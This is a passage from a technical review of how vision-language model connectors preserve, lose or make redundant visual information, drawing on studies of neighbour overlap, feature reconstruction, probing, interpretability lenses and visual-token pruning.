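"Information loss" covers three different changes. The most serious occurs when a connector gives the same output for two different inputs, as averaging did in the earlier brightness example. No later computation can then tell the inputs apart, because the language model usually receives image information only through the connector.

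Information can also survive in a form that is hard to read out, and how hard depends on the model reading it. Suppose a visual token contains two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the question is whether they are equal. The token determines the answer, but a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, can get at most three of the four combinations right. A small nonlinear network can get all four.

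A connector can also change the distances between images without removing any information. Suppose a query image has the features (0, 0), image A has (1, 0) and image B has (0, 2). A is the query's nearest neighbour. If the connector multiplies the first feature by 3, A moves to (3, 0) and B becomes the nearest. Dividing the first feature by 3 restores the original features.

Li and colleagues use "information loss" for all of these changes in *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), the main study of this question. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of what they measure may be a discrepancy between two representations rather than a true loss.

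### Neighbours before and after the connector

The study covers LLaVA with its MLP projector, Idefics2 with its perceiver resampler and Qwen2.5-VL with its patch merger. For each image, Li and colleagues averaged the patch features into one vector and the visual tokens into another. They then listed the image's $k$ nearest neighbours in a collection of images, once with each kind of vector. The neighbour-overlap ratio is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

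$$R(x,k) = \frac{|\,N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\,|}{k}$$

Suppose $k = 3$ and the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are another dog, a wolf and a fox before the connector, and the same dog, the same fox and a cat after it. Two of the three match, so the ratio is 0.67. The order within each list doesn't matter. In the example with images A and B, the ratio for $k = 1$ is 0 even though the connector lost no information.

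On images from SEED-Bench, VizWiz and VQAv2, with 10, 50 and 100 neighbours, the highest ratio was 0.616, for LLaVA with 100 neighbours. Images kept roughly half of their neighbours in LLaVA and Idefics2, and about a tenth in Qwen2.5-VL. Even a tenth is well above chance, since two random lists of 100 from a collection of 10,000 images would share about 1%.

The exact values depend on the method used to compare the vectors. In a check with vectors of LLaVA's dimensions, the ratio for ten neighbours was 0.55 with averaged vectors, 0.49 with the full set of patch vectors and 0.38 with the inner products of normalized vectors. The gap of 0.17 between the highest and lowest values is large on a scale from 0 to 1, although Li and colleagues call these differences minimal.

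To test whether the new neighbours were worse, they used CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph served as a query. Recall at 5 is the percentage of queries whose five nearest neighbours include another bird of the same species.

| Model | Neighbour overlap | Recall at 5, before | Recall at 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
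| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.74 | 26.44 |

LLaVA's recall fell by about 21% of its earlier value. (The paper's text gives 41.4%, which does not match its table.) Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours by far, yet its recall more than doubled.

A nearest-neighbour search is most sensitive to the directions in which the vectors vary most. If those directions in Qwen's patch features reflect lighting or background more than species, a connector that shrinks them will replace most of the neighbours while bringing birds of the same species closer together. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is patch merging and Qwen's training, which continued to update the image encoder. An encoder trained this way only needs to produce features that its merger can use, so the distances between them need not reflect how similar the images are. LLaVA's frozen encoder kept the distances learned in CLIP's training.

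The choice of distance also explains much of Qwen's gain. Qwen's recall at 5 improved by 14.7 points under Euclidean distance, which the table uses. With the inner product, it rose by only 2.5 points, from 24.23 before the connector to 26.70 after it, so Euclidean distance must have been a poor way to compare Qwen's original patch features. LLaVA and Idefics2 lost recall under both measures.

Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours tended to have higher recall, but the rank correlations were weak, between 0.08 and 0.28. Preserving neighbours may help a little, but a low overlap ratio doesn't imply that a connector has damaged the representation.

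Li and colleagues also looked for the rotation that best aligned the averaged vectors after the connector with those before it. LLaVA had the largest remaining error, at 16.62, compared with 4.93 for Idefics2 and 4.41 for Qwen2.5-VL, even though it had the highest neighbour overlap. The vectors may differ in scale between models, which would make these errors hard to compare.

### Rebuilding the patch features

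Neighbour lists describe whole images. To find losses in particular places, Li and colleagues trained a second network $f$ to work backwards from the visual tokens $C(Z)$ to the patch features $Z$. The error for patch $i$ is

$$L_i = \lVert z_i - f(C(Z))_i \rVert^2$$

A low error shows that the visual tokens still contain most of the patch feature, but a high error could mean either that the information is absent or that the network failed to extract it.

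Li and colleagues trained one network for each model on images from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. A three-layer MLP was enough for LLaVA because it has one visual token per patch. The other two models needed a network that could turn a shorter sequence into a longer one, so the team used a 16-layer transformer for them.

| Model | Numbers per image, before | Numbers per image, after | Reconstruction network | Error on COCO test images |
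|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 589,824 | 2,359,296 | MLP, 27 million parameters | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 663,552 | 262,144 | transformer, 844 million | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 737,280 | 516,096 | transformer, 843 million | 1.069 |

Li and colleagues normalized the features before training, so if the error is an average over all the numbers in a feature, as its size suggests, a network that always output the average feature would have an error of about 1. LLaVA's error of 0.087 then means the network recovered about 90% of the variation. Almost everything in LLaVA's patch features seems to survive the projector, even though the projector replaces half of the neighbours.

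Qwen's error of 1.069 is no better than guessing the average. It is also the same on all five test sets for which the paper reports it, from photographs taken by blind people to pictures of food. The reconstruction network probably learned nothing useful, so its failure is weak evidence about what the merger loses. The merger produces 70% as many numbers as it receives, and its outputs are good enough to find birds of the same species.

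The comparison between models is also unreliable because the measured error depends on the type of reconstruction network. For LLaVA on VizWiz, Li and colleagues measured an error of 0.050 with the MLP and 0.237 with a 40-million-parameter transformer, although the connector and images were the same. Some of the gap between LLaVA and Idefics2 may have the same cause. Idefics2's resampler probably does lose more, since it outputs only 40% as many numbers as it receives, but the experiment cannot determine how much more. Li and colleagues list this ambiguity as a limitation.

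Comparing images within one model avoids the problem, because the network stays the same. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those written by people. Idefics2's captions scored 66.13 for the quarter of COCO images with the lowest reconstruction error and 40.84 for the quarter with the highest. LLaVA's scored 86.96 and 73.98. Crowded or unusual pictures might be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, so this link need not be causal. The rank correlations are also modest, at −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA. Qwen showed no correlation, as one would expect if its reconstruction failed.

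A test on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, partly deals with the problem of difficult images. Some of the images have masks that mark the region containing the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the error was high inside that region, but more accurate when the error was high elsewhere. If difficult images were the whole explanation, accuracy would probably be lower when the error was high in either area, as it was for Idefics2. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered 18 instead of 8, and several patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error.

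Li and colleagues also tried to rebuild the pixels from LLaVA's vectors. The error was 0.213 with patch features and 0.244 with visual tokens, a small difference that they consider inconclusive.

### Position in the Q-Former's output

The earlier work on learned queries suggested that they might lose spatial information. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lost in Space* on the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. They gave each Q-Former an image and a text, joined its query outputs into one vector, and trained a single linear layer to answer from that vector.

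The probe had three tasks. In RefCOCOg, it had to predict the coordinates of the object that a phrase describes. In VSR, it had to predict whether a caption about the spatial relation between two objects was true. In region cell matching, it had to predict whether a described object was in a named cell, such as the top left, of a 3 × 3 grid over the image. Chance accuracy is 50% on the last two tasks, which are true-or-false.

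| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained with the probe | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg | 30.26 | 71.72 | 19.92 | 69.34 |
| VSR | 64.97 | 80.50 | 55.72 | 76.99 |
| Region cell matching | 69.49 | 81.35 | 63.08 | 80.86 |

The probe could locate few objects when the Q-Former was frozen. When Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained the two together, the RefCOCOg score more than doubled and slightly exceeded the 68.93 of ViLT, a model of similar size that works directly with image patches. Both versions of the Q-Former have the same queries, layers and output size, so the small set of outputs must be able to hold an object's position. The frozen version lacked accessible position information because its earlier training, on matching and writing captions, had not required it.

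A four-layer probe did not change this conclusion. Compared with a one-layer probe, it raised the frozen BLIP-2 Q-Former's score only from 30.26 to 34.49 on RefCOCOg, and the score on VSR stayed at 65. Probing the Q-Former's intermediate layers worked no better than probing its last, so the later layers had not erased spatial detail that a probe could easily read from earlier ones.

The frozen Q-Former handled topological relations, such as whether one thing is inside another, better than directional ones. On VSR captions, BLIP-2 scored 74.56 for topological relations but 42.05, which is below chance, for directional relations. Training the Q-Former raised the directional score to 75.00. The frozen Q-Former was also better at locating large objects and objects near the centre of the picture. Pantazopoulos and colleagues infer that the Q-Former summarizes the central objects and neglects the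 rest.

The Q-Former receives the phrase in these tests, so after joint training its outputs need to hold only the position of the object the phrase refers to. The study does not show that 32 outputs can hold the positions of everything a user might ask about. It also left out perceiver resamplers, such as the one in Idefics2, because they process the image without the text, so the probe would have to combine the two.

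### What a projector learns from fine-tuning

In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a connector on a specialist subject did not add specialist detail to its tokens, as might be expected if training determines what the tokens contain. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to classify images of leaf diseases, surface textures, skin diseases and humanitarian crises, training only the projector in one version and both the projector and the language model in another.

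They then trained a separate classifier on the visual tokens from each version to measure how much of the relevant detail the tokens contained. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Domain | Separate classifier: original projector | Separate classifier: fine-tuned projector | LLaVA: original | LLaVA: projector fine-tuned | LLaVA: projector and language model fine-tuned |
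|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Textures | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Skin diseases | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Humanitarian images | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Before fine-tuning, the separate classifier did much better than LLaVA. The visual tokens already contained information about leaf diseases, for example, that the language model did not use. Fine-tuning the projector alone improved LLaVA's answers in every domain but lowered the separate classifier's scores by 20 to 30%.

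Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the specialist attributes, even when its weights are frozen, and that the projector only adapts to help it. Their results show that LLaVA can improve without richer visual tokens, but when the language model is frozen, every improvement must come from a change in the projector. The projector probably learned to emphasize a few distinctions in a form that the language model could already connect to the class names, while losing other details. This would make the tokens more useful to this language model even though they are less informative to a new classifier.

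The separate classifier also underestimates what the tokens contain. With both parts fine-tuned, the classifier scored 0.53, 0.62, 0.25 and 0.72 in the four domains, and LLaVA scored higher in all of them. LLaVA's language model gets visual information only from these tokens, so they must hold more than the classifier could extract. A fall in the classifier's score therefore suggests, but does not prove, that fine-tuning removed information.

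### Missing or unused

More recent work has compared probes at several points along the path from encoder to answer. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear probes placed before and after the connector in two small models could tell whether two circles touched or overlapped and count the intersections in a line chart, with at least 99.47% accuracy. Vision-language models often fail these tasks. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the evidence to 13 models. Probes on the connector's output identified which of 20 categories an image belonged to with 74.4% to 78.5% accuracy, even when the image had nothing to do with the question. But a broad category is easy to preserve, so these results are little evidence of whether small details survive.

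In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on harder visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding matching points in two pictures. The models often scored near chance on tasks that their own image encoders could solve. Probes at every layer performed about as well as the encoder, so neither the connector nor the language model's layers had destroyed the information. Fine-tuning the language model improved performance more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

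Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, examined the connector more closely. With a driving simulator, they made sets of images that were identical except for one property: whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel was present, how many there were, where something was, or which way it faced. They trained linear probes on every layer of five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and on a second training variant of one of them. To compare tasks with different numbers of answers, they rescaled the accuracy $a$ by the chance level $c$:

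$$a' = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

An accuracy of 75% on a yes-or-no question becomes 50% on this scale.

In two of the models, Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, the probes' counting accuracy fell slightly at the connector, then rose above its earlier level inside the language model. In both models the image reaches the language model only through the connector, so the visual tokens must have contained the information all along, but it was harder for the probes to read at the connector.

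Probes on averaged encoder features also scored close to zero at identifying which of a truck's two indicator lights was on, because averaging removes the difference between left and right. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right halves separately, the probes reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL with the truck 5 metres away. In the middle layers of the language models, scores rose from about 10% to 90% even for probes that used a single average for the whole image, together with the vector at the last text token. The language model had turned the difference in location into a property that a linear probe could read directly.

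The connector was a strong bottleneck only for orientation, and only in InternVL3.5. That model has the smallest connector of the five, with 12.6 million parameters, and it also cuts images into tiles. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes. For small, distant objects, the encoder was the main weak point in every model.

In other cases, a probe on the last layer gave the right answer and the model did not. With the truck at 5 metres, InternVL3.5's accuracy was close to chance, while the probe's was nearly perfect. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and use "perceptual failure" for cases where no linear probe can find the information. All the connectors in the study are forms of MLP, so it offers no evidence about connectors that use learned queries. The test sets were also small, with 50 images per class at each distance.

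Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors are of each kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to look for evidence of both the object and the correct attribute in the language model's vectors at the visual positions. They found evidence of both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

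A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and counted how much more often the probe found nothing. If $u$ is the true share of errors in which the model had the evidence but did not use it, then

$$u \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after noise})}$$

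where both probabilities refer only to the questions that the model originally got wrong. For LLaVA, the top of the fraction is 15.6%, and the bound of 77.5% implies that the bottom is about 69%. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%. The formula assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as it does in the noisy pictures.

These figures also limit how many errors the connector could have caused by losing evidence. Missing evidence accounts for at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0% of Qwen's, and some of that evidence will already have been missing from the encoder's output. The limit doesn't cover evidence that the connector delivers in a form the language model cannot easily use. For example, the probe may still find the colour of a traffic light in the connector's output, and the error would then be attributed to the language model.

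Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the region containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, a difference that supports the distinction between missing and unused evidence. Most errors in both groups remained, so weak attention to the right region can explain only part of the problem.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) partially explains why models leave visual information unused. Models were much better at matching faces, shapes and other objects when they could attach a familiar name to them, even though their internal vectors retained enough information to match objects without one. Fine-tuning on the task reduced this dependence on names. *Sophon* (2026) describes a similar pattern for spatial direction. Linear probes could read direction from several image encoders with 83% to 85% accuracy,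 and the information was still present through the layers of the language model, but the model's answers did not reflect it.

Some studies attribute failures to the language model without ruling out the connector. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image hardly changed Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the image encoders of six models distinguished the altered images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. This shows that the encoders captured the change, but the failure could be in either the connector or the language model, and probing the encoders alone cannot determine which.

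Low probe scores can also be misleading. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a probe on averaged features can miss information that the separate patch features contain. In a cluttered picture, the average may show that something is red and something is square, but not whether they are the same object. A probe that first selects the relevant patches can recover which color and shape belong together.

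The clearest evidence of a bottleneck at the connector comes from changing the connector. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared image encoders and found that some models almost completely lost the ability to locate objects. The experimenters then replaced the two-layer MLP projector with a three-layer one, keeping all other settings fixed. This restored the ability in the model that used ViTDet-L, an encoder designed for object detection, and usually improved its question answering too. The encoder must have contained the positions, but the shallower projector had failed to make them usable. The deeper projector helped only partly with one version of VMamba, an encoder that does not use attention, and hardly at all with another.

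## What visual tokens contain and how many are redundant

Each probe in the previous section tests for a property that the experimenters chose in advance, such as a colour or a position. Two more open-ended methods from early 2026 list the words that a visual token most resembles, without training a classifier.

### Comparing visual tokens with the word table

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, introduced EmbedLens. It compares a visual token $h$ with every row $e_w$ of the table that gives each word its vector at the language model's input:

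$$s_w = \frac{h^{\top} e_w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_w\rVert}$$

This score, the cosine similarity, depends only on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths. The words with the highest scores serve as a description of the token. The same comparison works for the vectors at visual positions after any layer.

Fan and colleagues first checked whether these words match the picture. For photographs with labelled objects, they looked for each label among the top five words of the visual tokens. They tested LLaVA-1.5, which has an MLP projector, and InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have patch mergers. In the early and middle layers, EmbedLens found the labels more often than the logit lens did.

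Among the tokens inside an object's bounding box, about 2% had the object's label among their top words at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. The other tokens may still carry information about the image. For example, a box around a dog can also contain grass, and a token covering part of the dog may be closest to "fur" or "brown".

To find out how much one token can hold, Fan and colleagues made 70 images in which an object or a short string fits exactly into one patch. The model recognised six objects and gave the right colour and number for five of them. It could read "Jack" but usually failed on strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the language model's tokenizer splits into two pieces. Six objects is a small number, and neighbouring tokens may have helped because the encoder mixes information between patches. In one image, the model correctly answered that a 9 was green.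 It still answered green after the experimenters recoloured the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the colour around the digit.

### Comparing them with words in context

A row of the input table represents a word without any context. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compare visual tokens with words inside phrases instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Run about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model as plain text.
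2. Store the vectors of their words after eight of the layers, with at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry and layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between a visual token, taken from any layer, and all the stored vectors.
4. Return the five closest, each with the phrase it came from.

A token on a clock tower, for example, returned the word "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

Krojer and colleagues applied the method to 15 models. They built nine by joining three language models to three image encoders through a three-layer MLP, and trained only this connector, on detailed captions. The other six were released models from the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen families. GPT-5 judged each token using the five words and the image with the token's area outlined. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the area or to something elsewhere in the image. Its judgments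 matched the human majority in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

| Vectors that the visual token is compared with | Interpretable tokens, average over models and layers |
|---|---|
| Words in context (LatentLens) | 68% |
| Input word table | 32% |
| Output vocabulary (logit lens) | 24% |

A connector trained for only 100 steps scored about 12% with LatentLens, which is a rough estimate of how often the judge accepts a chance match.

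The share of visual tokens that were interpretable averaged only 33% to 35% in two of the larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model. The share reached 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer in most of the nine purpose-built models.

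### Why the readings disagree

The logit lens uses the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a prediction of the next word. At a visual position, it can therefore return a word that would come next instead of one that describes the patch. When an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" for that patch, while the logit lens returned "potato". The matrix also works best on vectors from the last layers. In the nine purpose-built models, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable with the logit lens in the early layers. In the models that use the OLMo language model, this rose to 60% to 80% near the last layer.

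The input table has a different limitation, which is that it gives each word a single vector for all its meanings. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, the first for tales and the second for floors of a building. The table's vector for "stories" might be (3, 1), since the word usually refers to tales. In the phrase "building with many stories", a few layers might change it to (1, 3). A visual token of (1, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the table's vector and more than 0.99 with the changed one.

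Krojer and colleagues also checked which layer the closest text vectors came from. Visual tokens at the language model's input mostly resembled text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, or layer 4 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The encoder has already put each patch in the context of the whole image, so it makes sense that its output resembles text vectors that the language model has put in context.

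The percentages also depend on the scoring rules. EmbedLens and the second row of the table make the same comparison but give very different percentages. Fan and colleagues counted only an exact match with one object label, while the GPT-5 judge accepted colours, textures, loosely related ideas and things in other parts of the image.

How closely visual tokens resemble words depends on what the connector has learned to do. In one of the nine models, replacing the MLP with a single matrix changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 percentage points, from 72.3%. When Krojer and colleagues instead trained the MLP to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share fell by 34 points. A token can evidently carry information the language model uses without resembling a relevant word. Retraining with a different random seed left the share almost unchanged, but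 on average only half of a token's five closest words stayed the same.

### Three groups of tokens in LLaVA-1.5

When Fan and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens by similarity, they found that many were almost identical, both within an image and across 10,000 different images. They divided the tokens into three groups:

- Sink tokens are nearly the same in every image. Some of them are attention sinks, which receive much attention regardless of the question.
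- Dead tokens are also nearly the same in every image, but receive little attention. Their closest words are punctuation marks and fragments of words.
- Alive tokens vary with the image and lie closer to the word vectors.

Fan and colleagues removed each of the first two groups from the input and measured the average score on four kinds of benchmark. For comparison, they removed as many randomly chosen alive tokens as there were dead ones.

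| Removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B | Share of visual tokens | Average score | Score on locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | about 10% | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | about 30% | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens | about 30% | 50.1 | 48.5 |

About 40% of the tokens therefore contribute nothing measurable on these benchmarks, though the table doesn't include a run with both groups removed. The gain from removing dead tokens comes almost entirely from the object localization tests. Scores on general questions, text reading and hallucination changed by at most 0.2 points.

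The dead tokens form in the image encoder, before the connector, and separate from the others around layer 21 of CLIP. An MLP projector applies the same function to every patch, so identical features become identical tokens. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has a larger language model, showed almost the same groups.

The groups did not appear in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. Fan and colleagues suggest that newer encoders produce less repetitive features. These models also join four patches into each token, and Qwen's developers trained the encoder further, so the cause is unclear from this comparison. The 40% figure applies to LLaVA-1.5 and can't be assumed to hold for current models.

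### Entering the language model at a later layer

If visual tokens already resemble text vectors from the middle layers of the language model, they may need little processing in its first layers. Fan and colleagues tested this by training versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the visual tokens enter at a later layer.

| Layer where visual tokens enter | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
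|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (original model) | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

Visual tokens can skip the first several layers with little loss in performance. Inserting them at layer 6 lowered the scores on general questions and text reading by less than a point and raised the score on locating objects by two points. Inserting them at layer 10 lowered every score. Some of the smaller differences may come from variation between the separate training runs.

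The length of the vectors helps to explain this. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and visual tokens are much longer than word vectors, so an addition of ordinary size hardly changes their direction. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built, visual tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their input vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. When Fan and colleagues shrank LLaVA's visual tokens to 1% of their length, the early layers changed them much more, but image understanding got worse. The model had not been trained on such short vectors, so the drop doesn't show that early processing is harmful in itself.

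In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the visual tokens changed much more. Their similarity to the input fell to about 0.10 by the last layers. Early layers may therefore contribute more to processing visual tokens in such models, but the late-entry experiment covers only LLaVA-1.5.

Some tasks need processing at the visual positions. Fan and colleagues trained two more versions of LLaVA-1.5, one without the attention step at those positions and one without the feed-forward step there. General scores fell by at most 0.9 points, but the score on locating objects fell from 54.0 to 50.6 in one version and to 37.2 in the other. The paper's main table and appendix swap the labels of the two versions, so it is unclear which step matters more.

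### Three kinds of redundancy

A visual token is redundant if removing it does not change the answer, but this can happen for different reasons. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn under a blue sky, and the question is about the colour of the dog's collar.

| Kind of redundancy | Example | When the model can drop the token |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate content | One of many patches of plain blue sky | Before the language model, whatever the question |
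| Irrelevant to the question | The entire sky | Once the question is known |
| Already copied to text | The collar, after its colour has reached the question's tokens | After the layer where the copying happened |

The distinction between duplicate and irrelevant tokens matters when the user asks a follow-up question. If the user next asks whether it is cloudy, a model that dropped only duplicates still has a patch of sky to use, while one that dropped everything irrelevant to the first question does not. Similarly, the collar token is unnecessary only while the user is asking about the collar's colour, and answering a question about its buckle may require the token again.

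Most compressing connectors process the image without the question, so they target duplicates. InstructBLIP's Q-Former is an exception because it also receives the instruction, which lets it leave out irrelevant content as well. No connector can use the third kind of redundancy, because the copying happens later, inside the language model.

### Pruning as a test of redundancy

In pruning, researchers delete some of a trained model's visual tokens and measure how much its scores fall. FastV (Chen et al., 2024) was an early pruning method that requires no retraining. After layer $K$ of the language model, it ranks the visual tokens by the average attention they receive from all other tokens and deletes the lowest $R$ per cent.

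The following scores are averages over two captioning tests (NoCaps and Flickr30k) and two question-answering tests (A-OKVQA and MMMU), with deletion after layer 2.

| Model | All tokens | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 69.7 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 61.7 |

Deleting half of the image tokens left the scores almost unchanged and reduced the estimated computation by 45%. The effect of stronger pruning depended on the task. Deleting 90% of the tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on Flickr30k captions from 67.9 to 43.7, while its MMMU score went from 34.8 to 35.0. A test that a model can do equally well with a tenth of the image tokens gives little evidence of how much visual information is redundant.

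Random deletion helps show which kind of redundancy visual tokens have. Chen and colleagues deleted a random half of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens before the language model in one test and after layer 2 in another, which used a retrained copy of the model. The average score fell by 0.8 points in both tests. Random deletion removes relevant tokens as often as irrelevant ones, so the information the tasks needed must have been present in several tokens. Copying in the first two layers can't explain much of this result, because the score fell no further when the tokens were deleted before those layers.

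Two of the models that Chen and colleagues pruned, including Qwen-VL-Chat in the table above, have query connectors. With 90% of its tokens deleted, Qwen-VL-Chat lost 8.0 points, compared with 14.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 8.3 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The two LLaVA models have the same type of connector, but their losses differ by about as much as those of Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5-7B, so these numbers aren't evidence that the connector type matters.

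Pruning lowered the scores of InstructBLIP-13B more than those of LLaVA-1.5-13B. Deleting half of InstructBLIP's visual tokens after layer 2 lowered its score from 45.5 to 43.1 on AI2D, a test on diagrams, from 52.1 to 50.4 on SEED-Bench, and from 24.2 to 22.2 on MM-Vet. LLaVA's scores on the same tests changed by less than one point. Chen and colleagues think the Q-Former had already discarded information, so its output contained less redundancy. If InstructBLIP has 32 query outputs, as BLIP-2 does, only 16 were left after pruning.

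Deleting the tokens after layer 5 instead lowered InstructBLIP's scores on these tests by at most 1.1 points. The three extra layers give the text tokens more opportunity to copy visual content, which may have made up for part of the loss.

### Pruning what a patch merger has already compressed

Current patch-merger models still have many redundant tokens. *When Vision Becomes Text* (Ou, Song and colleagues, 2026) pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SIEVE, which also needs no retraining. At the paper's resolution of 1,008 × 1,008 pixels, the merger turns 5,184 patches into 1,296 visual tokens. The table gives average performance on seven benchmarks as a percentage of the unpruned model's.

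| Tokens kept | SIEVE | FastV |
|---|---|---|
| 432 of 1,296 | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| 288 of 1,296 | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| 144 of 1,296 | 96.7% | 87.5% |

With 144 tokens, the model had one token for every 36 patches and still kept most of its performance. A merger combines only neighbouring patches, so a large area of sky still produces many similar tokens. The fixed resolution probably added to the redundancy, since many benchmark photographs are smaller than 1,008 pixels on a side and enlarging them adds tokens without adding detail. Performance fell most on text reading, with the TextVQA score dropping from 77.2 to 72.5, or about 6%, while the MME score dropped by about 1%.

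SIEVE's design makes it possible to compare the three kinds of redundancy. It starts with a score for each visual token:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i^2\, r_i^2$$

Here $a_i$ measures the visual token's relevance by the attention from text tokens to it. The residual $r_i$ measures how much of the token's vector remains after subtracting its best approximation by a combination of text vectors. A low value is supposed to indicate that the text tokens already contain its content. SIEVE picks the token with the highest score, then multiplies the scores of similar tokens by $1 - g$ before picking the next, where $g$ is the squared cosine similarity between the tokens' residual vectors. A token with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the one just picked keeps only 19% of its score.

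Ou and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, keeping 64 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 tokens. The percentages are averages over four benchmarks.

| Version of SIEVE | Performance relative to the full model |
|---|---|
| Complete | 96.6% |
| Without the relevance measure $a$ | 96.0% |
| Without the absorption measure $r$ | 96.1% |
| Without the penalty for similar tokens | 90.1% |

Avoiding duplicates matters far more than the other two parts. Their effects are too small to interpret, since changing SIEVE's settings moved the result by about half a point.

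The absorption measure is also indirect. Across LLaVA-1.5's layers, the share of the visual vectors that text vectors can reproduce rose from 0.8% to 20.9% on POPE, a test with questions about whether objects are present, and from 1.7% to 39.6% on TextVQA. Ou and colleagues interpret this as text absorbing visual content. But the two sets of vectors could also come to share directions unrelated to the picture, so only an intervention can show that content was copied.

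A large performance drop in a pruning test may mean that the method ranked the tokens badly, not that the deleted tokens were necessary. With 64 of 576 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 74.0% of its performance under FastV and 96.0% under SIEVE on the same eight benchmarks. The best available method therefore gives a lower limit on redundancy, which a better method could raise.

*Messages, Not Tokens* (Qian, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking tokens one by one is wrong in principle because attention passes on a weighted sum. Two contributions of the vector $v$ add up to $2v$, but the equal-sized contributions $v$ and $-v$ cancel. The paper's method chooses a set of tokens that covers different parts of the evidence and averages the deleted tokens into the ones that remain. With 80.2% fewer visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 97.8% of its performance. Because the remaining tokens contain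 material from the deleted ones, this result shows how far the set can be compressed, not how many of its tokens were unnecessary.

### Why 64 of 576 is not the same test as 7 of 64

LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens per image and Idefics2 uses 64. Keeping 64 tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 7 in Idefics2 removes about 89% of the tokens from each, but the two tests measure different things.

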